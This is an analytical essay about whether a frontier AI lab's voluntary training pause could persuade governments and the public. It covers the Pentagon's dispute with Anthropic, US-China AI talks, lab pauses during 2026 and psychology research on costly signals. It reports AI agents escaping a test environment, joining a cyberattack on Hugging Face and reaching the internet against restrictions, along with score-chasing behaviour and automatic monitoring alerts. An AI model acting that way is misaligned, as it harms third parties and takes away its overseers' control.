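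On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

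Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed on March 3.

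Rivals took over quickly. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts. The eight were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

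But the government did not completely cut ties with Anthropic. The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April, Anthropic offered agencies its new Mythos model for finding software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using it. By June, according to a Financial Times report that Fudan University cites, six Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

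The measures alarmed businesses at first. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. The California court suspended them on March 26, so nobody knows whether that estimate was right. In late May, investors put $65 billion into the company at a valuation of $965 billion, so the dispute clearly hadn't crippled it.

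Retired military officers, Catholic theologians and technology trade groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, although both companies had taken on Pentagon work. On the other side, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer added that when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses, the military can't be sure what it will be able to do.

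### Two rulings on two laws

The government had designated Anthropic under both supply chain laws. The company challenged the designations in separate courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
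| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, 2-1 |

In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. It noted that private negotiations had stayed respectful, and that officials raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the disagreement became public.

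The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but considered them irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had said it couldn't switch off a model the Pentagon was already using. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and didn't cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

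On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

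The remark about amber may matter more than the outcome to a lab considering a pause. A lab that stops training has only aging models to offer, so the Pentagon would have an ordinary commercial reason to leave and wouldn't need to call the lab a security risk.

### How a pause would differ

Refusing two uses of a model is very different from halting development. Anthropic kept training throughout the dispute and released stronger models in June. It was also defending limits on its own product, not asking the government to impose a slowdown on everyone.

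A paused lab might provoke less anger. Hegseth's main accusation was that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, and he could hardly say that of a lab that stopped training but let the military keep using its existing models. But a paused lab would also have less to bargain with. Agencies that had just dropped Claude wanted Mythos, presumably because it was so good at finding security flaws, and a year into a halt, a lab would probably have nothing comparable to offer. The more likely danger is therefore that the government would lose interest in the lab, when the pause depends on getting the government's attention.

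The dispute shows how fast a government can replace a lab when other companies will accept its terms. It also shows that a costly stand on principle can fail to win over the people in power. Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's refusal as "corporate virtue-signaling", though it put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

### Trump's brakes and the China hotline

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. That week Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown.

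The remark is strong evidence that this administration would not welcome a lasting halt, but weaker evidence that it would punish one. OpenAI had said it would resume once it had better safeguards, so Trump was not facing the loss of a leading lab.

The same week, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the deal, which use almost the same words. However, the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said that China had agreed to use it too, while the Chinese State Council still called it AI.

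Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

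The plans grew somewhat in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump also used the trip to oppose global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

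Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is close to one of the limits the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for defending nine months earlier. But "involved" is vague, and there is no sign that Anthropic's stand influenced the agreement.

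None of these agreements obliges either country to slow down. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons. Still, a government that thought AI was harmless wouldn't need a channel for warning its main competitor about accidents. The channel might also help a paused lab, because Washington could use it to pass the lab's evidence to Beijing.

A Commerce Department order is better evidence that the US government will sometimes choose restraint. On June 12 the department used its export control powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* attributes the government's pressure to a hacking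 incident linked to China.

An administration determined to beat China still restricted two leading American models when it saw an immediate security threat. But the order limited who could use the models and left Anthropic free to develop better ones. It also applied only to Anthropic, which objected that other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. A rule like that would not stop a paused lab's rivals.

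### How China received the American calls

Chinese officials have sounded more open to cooperation on AI safety than Trump has. During his September visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the preparatory talks candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China gives up nothing by making such statements, and none of them includes a promise that Chinese developers would slow down if an American lab did.

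Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that they said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. People who think this way could easily see a pause by an American lab as a sign that the lab was in trouble, or as a trick to make China slow down.

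The most detailed Chinese response to Anthropic's June essay comes from five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. They don't dismiss the danger, but they think the proposal was entangled with Anthropic's share sale and with American security policy. They make four main objections:

- Anthropic urged others to slow down but gave only a vague indication that it might do so itself.
- Its two limits on military use mainly protect Americans. They leave room for most foreign military and intelligence work, including the help it gives the NSA.
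- As AI moves onto classified military networks, outsiders will find it harder to check whether anyone has really stopped.
- Arms treaties cover weapons that change slowly, whereas AI models would go through several generations while governments were still negotiating.

A unilateral halt would fully answer the first objection but none of the other three. A Chinese official might suspect that a lab with engineers at the NSA had moved its training somewhere secret. For Chinese officials to believe the halt was real, the lab would need inspectors whom China trusts, and the US government would have to let them in.

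The Fudan researchers also argue that states treat rapid AI progress as a core security interest, so no state is inclined to restrict itself, and that companies face similar pressures. If that is right, a lone pause would persuade neither government. But the researchers were assessing a call for a pause from a company that released two new models five days later. They had no example of a frontier lab that had paused development indefinitely.

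There is much less evidence about Chinese labs. Axios reported that the employees who signed the July letter came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and didn't mention any Chinese developer. An American lab that paused would have to guess how its Chinese competitors would react.

### When a government might choose rules

A government is more likely to write rules if replacing the lab wouldn't solve its problem. In February the Pentagon could get what it wanted by changing suppliers, because other companies accepted terms that Anthropic wouldn't. If a lab paused because it had found a danger common to all frontier models, a new supplier's models would pose the same danger. The lab would have to demonstrate the danger in its rivals' models as well as its own. Evaluators who work inside several labs could help, if the labs let them compare findings.

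The lab should also keep its existing models available to the government. This would remove the most obvious reason to compel the lab or call it a supply chain risk. The lab would sacrifice less by pausing, but it would still give up its lead, which is the larger sacrifice.

The government's reaction may also depend on how the lab announces the pause. In February, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public, and the California court concluded that the government wanted to make an example of the company. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials about Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and it held the model back from general release. Within two weeks of the announcement, Amodei was discussing ways to collaborate with the White House. The two cases also differ in that Mythos gave the government something it wanted. Still, a lab planning to pause could brief officials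 before publishing its reasons, so that the government doesn't learn about the pause from the news and the public still sees the signal.

Officials also seem to respond more to immediate threats. Mythos's ability to find hidden security flaws pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, Axios reported, and the June export order followed the same pattern. A lab that stopped because its models could break into government systems would probably get officials' attention sooner than one that feared losing control of a future model. The resulting rules might cover only hacking and leave rivals free to build the systems the lab feared most.

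China is the hardest part of the problem. As long as U.S. officials believe Chinese developers would use an American slowdown to take the lead, they have a reason to replace any lab that stops. The new talks could offer an alternative if Washington used them to seek matching limits on Chinese developers. But the lab would have to stay paused while the two governments negotiated, even as its American rivals kept training models and selling to the Pentagon.

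## What the training pauses of 2026 cost the labs

The training pauses that labs made in 2026 were partial and lasted days or weeks, while a government would need months to write rules and probably years to negotiate a treaty. OpenAI halted training twice after its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic then delayed its next pretraining run, though no incident had prompted the delay.

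| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | A model in training reached the internet against restrictions | None, according to the company |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | Two weeks | At most 11 days | At least six weeks |
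| What the lab wanted first | Better security and monitoring | A confirmed fix and further testing | Better security and alignment |

### OpenAI's two halts

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, shut it down, and then paused training for two weeks. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

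OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including the research group Redwood Research, which concluded that the agents had been chasing a high score, not following a longer-term plan. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also installed monitoring tools meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools pause the model automatically.

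The first halt doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back much. The company moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, but by early September it had launched GPT-6 Astra and begun training a more powerful model. Astra was so popular that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save computing power for existing ones, Siddiqui reported. When chips are that scarce, a lab that pauses training can make up part of the loss by using some of them to serve paying customers.

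The second halt came after a model in training got onto the internet on September 20 despite OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later. It had stopped running its most capable models altogether, and said it would resume training once it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

This halt was shorter than the first but probably cost more per day, because a lab that relies on AI for much of its research loses its best tools when it stops using its strongest models internally. OpenAI resumed on October 1, after adding safeguards and barring frontier models from the internet during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report of October 23. On October 22, Redwood and the evaluation group METR said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.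 OpenAI had set the condition for resuming and decided for itself when it had met it.

### Anthropic's quieter pause that summer

Anthropic also stopped some training after its models took unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests, which it disclosed in July. For several weeks it halted the reinforcement learning it considered riskiest, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. By September 1 most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of the riskier training was still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

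This pause visibly took staff time away from product work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Nolan says these transfers began in April, so the July incidents can't have caused all of them.

Outsiders learned of Anthropic's summer pause, and of OpenAI's first halt, only after most of the halted work had restarted. An undisclosed pause can't put pressure on rivals or governments while it lasts, but it is harder to dismiss as a publicity stunt because the lab gave up the time before anyone could praise it.

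### What Anthropic stopped in November

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on November 30. He wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and to make its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Anthropic kept selling its current models and continued smaller research and development projects during the pause, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), a summary of several news reports. The company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November.

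In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards over the previous months, mainly from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). It was transferring more than 100 other employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

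After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The progress Anthropic loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up that research. If the speedup would be 20%, Anthropic loses a little under three days of progress.

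Anthropic hasn't promised to keep up most of its voluntary measures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei calls the measures "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, it can drop them without breaking a promise, so they don't tie its hands. Any signal they send has to come from the costs Anthropic has already borne.

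### Why the shares went up

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement and closed 15.86% higher, at $106.45. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report published that morning, valued the company at $1.32 trillion when the shares stood at about $100. Based on that figure, the rise added about $85 billion to the company's value at the open and $190 billion by the close.

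At first sight this is awkward for anyone who calls the delay a sacrifice, since an act that makes its owners richer isn't a costly signal. But the rise doesn't show that the delay caused it. Several other things could have moved the shares:

- 金融界 linked the rise to rumors that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and to an analyst's forecast of about 10% growth that month. It didn't mention the delay.
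- Investors expected Anthropic to announce a discovery about encryption, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Rumors of a breakthrough had circulated all weekend.
- The whole market rose. The Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45% that day, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

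Economists usually measure an announcement's effect by comparing a share's movement with its normal behavior, estimated from months of earlier trading. But Anthropic had been listed for 11 days and traded on only six of them. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that on the first day the shares passed $111 and fell back to about $97 within minutes. They dropped as low as $73.85 the following week, then gained about 11% on the Friday before the announcement. A 7% rise is unremarkable for a share this volatile.

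The delay may even have lowered the share price. If the delay alone would have cut the company's value by 3%, other news would have had to add about 10% to produce the rise at the open. That is plausible, because the shares had gained more than that on Friday, when nobody outside the company had heard of a delay. The rise does show that investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster, since a rumor would be unlikely to offset a loss of 30% or 40%. By contrast, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]* describes invented analysts who expect an indefinite halt to cut Anthropic's value by 50% to 70%.

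The strength of the signal depends on the cost Anthropic expected when it made the decision, not on how the market moved afterwards. A newly listed company that postpones its next major product risks a fall in its share price. Anthropic limited that risk by announcing the delay after the share sale, when it already had the investors' money. Announcing it before the sale would have been a stronger signal, because it could have reduced the amount the company raised.

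### Staff time and a place in the race

The staff transfers are the sacrifice that outsiders can check most easily, and probably the one an insincere lab would find hardest to justify. Pay is the smaller part of the loss. Even if 150 specialists cost $3 million a year each, the total is $450 million, while Anthropic expected to spend about $70 billion in the coming year. The larger part is the work they would otherwise have done on more capable models, which few other people can do. Anthropic can move them back, but a team that has gone six months without its senior leaders will have fallen behind.

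The harm to Anthropic's competitive position is harder to estimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, which would reduce Anthropic's relative loss. OpenAI's two halts totaled three to four weeks, though they affected a different stage of development.

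On the day of the listing, Amodei told CNBC that AI progress was like a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and that Anthropic had in effect chosen 90 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). By that comparison, Anthropic is giving up more than half of its possible speed but still going 50% faster than before, which would not be very reassuring to someone worried about where AI is heading.

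Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. If its next model would raise that by a fifth, or $16 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost a little under $2 billion in sales. In the earlier invented example of separation, a lab that only pretended to see danger would pay up to $4 billion to be believed, so it would have accepted this loss too. This rough estimate would be even lower if, as another commenter suspected, Anthropic was between training runs anyway. Someone replied that faking a delay so publicly would be outrageous and that an employee would expose it. That is plausible of a completely fake delay, but less so if Anthropic had merely chosen a convenient time to pause.

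The pause on releases could be the most expensive measure, because released models bring in revenue immediately, while pretraining takes much longer to do so. But Anthropic had launched two models that month, so the first few weeks without another launch would cost it very little.

### Who could order a longer halt

Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale also gave Anthropic thousands of new shareholders who want a profit, and some people assume they would now prevent a full pause.

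They don't have the votes to do that. Fortune described the arrangement in October, when Anthropic filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold, through a separate company, one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They could give away most of their own shares without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

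Under Anthropic's voting rules, the founders and the trust's directors could halt training at any time, and outside shareholders could do little except sell or sue. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) that Amodei promised on listing day that business and political pressure would not set the pace of development. The voting rules let him keep that promise. They also make Anthropic's behavior better evidence of what its founders believe, whether it pauses or carries on, because the founders can't claim that shareholders overruled them.

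Money limits a lab's ability to pause more than votes do. By September, Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, according to AiSeek's account of its finances. It would still owe that money if it stopped training. Cloud platforms run by Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which are also competitors, generated about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The proceeds of the share sale would cover about 14 months of spending at $70 billion a year, even if the company had no revenue. That is long enough for a serious pause, but Anthropic would have to cancel or resell a lot of computing power to sustain an indefinite one.

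### Stopping after an accident and stopping before one

OpenAI's halts and Anthropic's delay are evidence of different things. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had strong reasons to stop, including lawsuits, angry governments and the chance of a second attack. It would probably have stopped even if its leaders had not feared AI at all.

Suppose people think a lab is equally likely to be sincere about the danger or pretending. Suppose also that after a serious incident, a sincere lab halts training 95% of the time and a pretender 80% of the time. A halt should then raise their estimate that the lab is sincere only from 50% to 54%, while a refusal to halt should lower it to 20%. Now suppose that when nothing has gone wrong, a sincere lab delays training 30% of the time and a pretender 5%. A delay should then raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

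That favors Anthropic's kind of pause, but a pretender may have been more than 5% likely to delay in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety's coalition had just condemned Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on listing day. A Congress more interested in regulating AI was due to take office in January. If a pretender under that much pressure would delay 20% of the time, the estimate rises only to 60%. Anthropic also had incidents of its own that summer, so its claim to have acted before anything went wrong is true of this delay but not of the whole year.

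An accident is much better evidence that the danger is real than a delay prompted by worry alone, whatever the lab's motives. OpenAI's second halt showed that its first round of fixes hadn't been enough. People already knew that Amodei was worried, and he specifically denied that any incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted Anthropic's delay, so even an official who trusted him learned nothing new about the danger from it.

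After the summer pauses, Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether they were a success for the employees' July letter, and added that next time labs should slow down before losing control of anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic's November delay is the kind Roon asked for, but it doesn't meet Adler's standard because the company alone decides how long it lasts.

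### Whether anyone followed

No rival has yet announced a delay to match Anthropic's. OpenAI responded within hours with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Lotz's report on the two essays also describes OpenAI's proposal for shared safety standards, but the only OpenAI delay it mentions is the one from September.

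Other frontier labs have shown even less sign of joining in. In early September, Nolan described Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal a training pause, and no third lab appears in the reporting on the November delay. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could therefore have gained ground while the two leaders paused training.

Rivals' response to the November delay is weak evidence that they would not follow a full halt. They had only days to respond, and a competitor that expects Anthropic to be training again in January has little reason to change its plans. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some competitive disadvantage, and a rival might let them fall behind.

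Investors were not worried either. Anthropic's shares reached a new high of $123.18 on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), though news about cryptography was again moving the market. The delay was then only weeks old. If Anthropic extends it in January because its safeguards aren't ready, and a rival releases a better model in the meantime, the cost will be much easier to see.

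## Whether people believe warnings that go against the speaker's interest

A pause can sway the public only if people reason roughly as signalling theory predicts. Psychologists have studied whether they do since the 1960s, with criminals, politicians, climate researchers and solar-panel volunteers as the speakers. Their results suggest that a pause could help convince people a lab is sincere, but is less likely to lead to new laws.

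Speakers can go against their own interest in two ways. They can argue for something that would hurt them if it happened, as an AI company does when it asks for rules that would cost it money. Or they can accept a loss before they have persuaded anyone, as a lab would by halting its training. Most of the experiments test only the first way, and the few that test the second involve small losses.

### Arguing for something that would hurt the speaker

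Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people an argument about law enforcement that came from either a criminal or a high-status source. The criminal was as persuasive as the high-status source when he argued for stronger enforcement, but had little effect when he argued for weaker enforcement. A chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly attributes the result to trust, since people seem more honest when they have nothing to gain.

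The criminal gave up nothing by speaking, but his words were informative because he would be worse off if people believed him. A liar in his position would have said something else. Listeners could work this out because they knew what a criminal would want, but people may not know what an AI lab wants. If they think strict rules would shut out its competitors, a lab that asks for such rules seems to be serving its own interest, as a criminal would be if he argued for weaker police.

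Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied why listeners discount a message they expected from the speaker. They proposed that listeners consider why the speaker is taking a position. When a politician praises environmental protection to environmentalists, people can assume the politician is trying to please the audience. That explanation doesn't work if the politician says the same thing to business owners, so the most likely remaining explanation is that the facts support the speech.

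A listener might suspect a speaker of two kinds of bias. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the truth but says what is convenient. A speaker with a knowledge bias is honest but has a one-sided view, perhaps after a career among like-minded people. A costly halt by Anthropic would be good evidence against a reporting bias but not against a knowledge bias, since its founders already feared AI. The same halt would be more persuasive from a lab whose leaders had always dismissed the danger.

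Labs know more about their models than anyone else does, which can make suspicion of their motives more damaging. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, ran five experiments in which people estimated the value of used cars, often with advice from someone who had examined the car. The adviser was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral, and advisers varied in how much they knew about cars. The adviser's bias affected people's estimates more when the adviser was an expert. In the model that predicts this result, people correct the adviser's estimate for bias, then weight it mainly by the adviser's expertise.

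Suppose a lab puts the chance of a disaster at 60%, and two listeners start at 20%. The first thinks the lab exaggerates by 20 percentage points and adjusts its figure to 40%. The second thinks the lab understates the danger by 20 points and adjusts its figure to 80%. If both give the adjusted figure and their own estimate equal weight, they end up at 30% and 50%. If the same warning came from someone with little expertise, and they gave the adjusted figure only a tenth of the weight, they would end up at 22% and 26%. Because people think the lab has expertise, their assumptions about its interests greatly affect how they respond to its warning.

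### Politicians and partisans

In *Politicians and trustworthiness* (2010), Combs and Keller ran three studies in which people saw a politician either praise an opponent or do something more usual, such as attack the opponent or boast. Regardless of party, people found the politician who praised an opponent more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him.

These results suggest that a lab could gain trust by speaking against its own interest, but the studies measured trust in the politician, not belief in a claim about the world. They are also slightly weaker evidence about statements against interest, because praising an opponent isn't against a politician's interest if it wins votes, and a cynical politician would do it too. Anthropic has a similar problem, since its reputation for caution has been good for business.

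Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs came closer to testing whether people will accept an unwelcome fact. In their experiment, described in The Monkey Cage (2018), 1,338 people read an article in which a Republican politician denied the scientific consensus on climate change. Some read only the article, while others also read a nearly identical correction from climate scientists, Democrats or Republicans. Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when the correction came from Republicans. The difference was largest on whether climate change is serious, where corrections from Republicans were as much as 15% more effective than those from scientists.

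Both Democrats and Republicans agreed more with a climate correction from Republicans than with one from Democrats. Republicans may have trusted their own side regardless of the speaker's interest, but party loyalty can't explain the Democrats' response. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who defends climate science is persuasive because the stance is rare and potentially costly.

The results for scientists were better in the pilot study, which had 970 people. On a scale from 1 to 10, Republicans' average belief that climate change exists was 6.4 without a correction, 7.2 after one from scientists and 7.6 after one from Republicans. Across everyone in the pilot, though, average belief was slightly higher after a correction from scientists (8.5) than after one from Republicans (8.4), so the speaker who does best with sceptics may not be the best one for the whole public.

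Later work was less encouraging. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that cited a scientific consensus with plain corrections. Citing the consensus was no more effective, even when politicians from the reader's own party endorsed it, and an endorsement from the other party could make the correction less credible. Only about a fifth of the respondents in Benegal and Scruggs's main experiment were Republicans, so their most striking result comes from fairly small groups. It is reasonable to expect an unlikely messenger to help somewhat, but not to base a strategy on a gain of 15%.

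### Advocates who follow their own advice

Climate researchers often hear that they fly too much to lecture anyone about carbon, and Attari, Krantz and Weber have measured how much this criticism damages their credibility. AI companies face a similar complaint, that they warn about a technology they keep building.

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who advises people to save energy and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Somebody then asks how much energy he uses at home. In one version, he has a modest house and a low bill, and uses a slightly more expensive green electricity provider. In the other, he has a large house and a high bill, and has done nothing about either.

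On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second, close to the 0.55 and 0.00 in the team's 2016 study. Support for his policy changed much less. It was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when he saved energy, as if one person in five had moved a single step, such as from neutral to support. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and may have been chance. The difference in credibility was 22% of its scale, while the typical difference in policy support was only 5%. If a pause worked the same way, it would increase the lab's credibility far more than support for the rules it wants.

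Of the 34 people in the survey who found the researcher least credible, 26 opposed his carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. This result is much more dramatic than the previous one, but it deserves less weight because people rated his credibility after saying what they thought of the policy. Some of them probably found him credible because they liked the tax.

The experiment compared a researcher who follows his own advice with one who ignores it, but had no version that left out his energy use, so it can't separate the reward for good behaviour from the penalty for hypocrisy. This hardly matters for Anthropic, which already warns about AI while building it. A pause would move the company from the position of the researcher who ignores his advice to that of the one who follows it. A lab that had never said much about the danger might gain less.

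Attari and colleagues also tested whether a hypocrite can regain credibility. They told 1,772 people about a researcher who used to fly constantly or waste energy at home. If he had since changed, people found him about as credible as a researcher with a small carbon footprint. Flying only twice a year earned him roughly as much credibility as giving up flying. People seem to judge advocates by what they do now, which is encouraging for a lab with a long history of racing to develop AI. The result also suggests that a partial pause might earn much of the credibility of a full one, at least with people who don't look closely at what the lab has stopped.

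People don't necessarily reward the largest sacrifice. Participants in the 2016 study cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about flying, although Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* notes that flying usually adds more to a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues think many people excuse flying as part of the job. People might excuse a lab for training new models on the same grounds. If so, a lab that stopped would gain less by comparison.

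The best evidence on whether paying a cost makes a speaker more persuasive comes from Connecticut, where 56 towns ran a campaign between 2012 and 2015 to get residents to buy solar panels. A volunteer "ambassador" promoted the panels in each town, but about two thirds of them didn't buy any through the campaign. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the volunteers who did buy panels recruited 38% more residents than those who didn't. That is about 19 extra installations per town, with a plausible range of 4 to 34.

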